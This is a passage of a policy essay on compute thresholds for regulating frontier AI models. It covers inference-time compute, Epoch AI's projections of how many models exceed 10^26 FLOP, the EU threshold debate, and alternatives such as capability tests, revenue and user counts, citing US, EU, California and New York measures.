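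Toby Ord raises a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A threshold for training compute doesn't account for what a model gains from using more compute to answer. DeepSeek-V3's active parameters imply about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per output token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴. After about 4.4 billion such answers, using the model has taken more compute than training it did. More importantly, a user with a large budget can have the model try a hard problem thousands of times, and nothing about the training run shows what that user might achieve.

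Adding up all the computation during use wouldn't solve this, because a chatbot that answers a billion simple questions would look more dangerous than one that spends a month planning a single cyberattack. Testing models with as much reasoning as a determined user could afford would be more useful. A compute threshold could still select the models for those tests, but it would miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous only with a lot of reasoning. Reinforcement learning also relies on models generating long answers, but it is less of a problem for the law because it happens during training, and the California and New York laws count it.

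### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold also includes more models every year. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers combined trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models to project how many notable models would exceed a given amount of compute:

| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
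|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The projection counts each training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. A law that counted every separately released version would cover more models. The projection also leaves out models that don't meet Epoch AI's criteria for notability, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large difference at lower levels of compute. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

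Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. Only two have estimates above the 10²⁶ threshold: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Claude estimate is speculative, and its likely range starts at half the threshold. The list is too old to test a projection for 2027, but growth at the frontier has continued. If the largest runs are now near 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as a 10,000-fold rise since GPT-3 would imply, a run of 10²⁶ was at the frontier about two years ago. That makes the conservative figure of 10 models look too low, but it isn't enough to tell whether 30 or 80 is more accurate.

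Outsiders can't count exactly how many models exceed the threshold, so a regulator needs developers' own records. Besides the 33 models, Epoch AI lists 22 that are probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but might not be. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 70B, the method gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times the real figure and wrongly puts the model above the European threshold.

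France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the number without a new law. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

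Hooker suggests thresholds that change as the field does. A law could cover, for example, every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would qualify. But developers keep their largest runs secret, so a company might not know before training whether the law would cover its model. A moving threshold also makes sense only if the compute needed to train a dangerous model rises too. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, that model doesn't become safer because other models are trained with more compute.

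### Alternatives to size

Each alternative becomes measurable at a different time and misses different models:

| Measure | When it is known | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, if the developer follows its plan | Efficient or distilled models, and reasoning at answer time |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Spending on compute | Before training, as a budget | Dangerous models that are cheap to train |
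| Company revenue | Before training | Dangerous models from small companies |
| Number of users | After release | Models that a company uses only internally |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, and US federal policy now relies on them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, introduces the term "covered frontier model" without a parameter or compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

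This approach would cover a small model with dangerous cyber abilities, but a model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Since the tests are classified, a company may not be able to tell in advance whether its model will qualify, though it can ask. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not relied only on voluntary cooperation.

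Congress has been considering firmer rules. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The service also describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

Tests and compute thresholds work well together because they apply at different times. Testing every model thoroughly would be too expensive, so someone has to choose which ones to test. A law can use compute to make that first selection before training ends, and later exempt models from further duties if tests show they are harmless. It would also be sensible to run a few cheap tests on models below the threshold, at least on those that match the scores of models above it.

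Revenue and spending measure the developer more than the model. New York's original $100 million test had an advantage over a fixed number of operations because the effective threshold would have risen automatically as chips improved and the same money bought more compute. The revenue test that replaced it is better at sparing companies that can't afford much paperwork, but it also gives lighter duties to a well-funded startup that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it earns much. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that passes $500 million in January keeps the lighter duties until the next year.

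Harm from a model could spread further if more people use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But a regulator can't count users before release, and a company may run its most capable model for months without offering it to anyone. SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, by default every three months.
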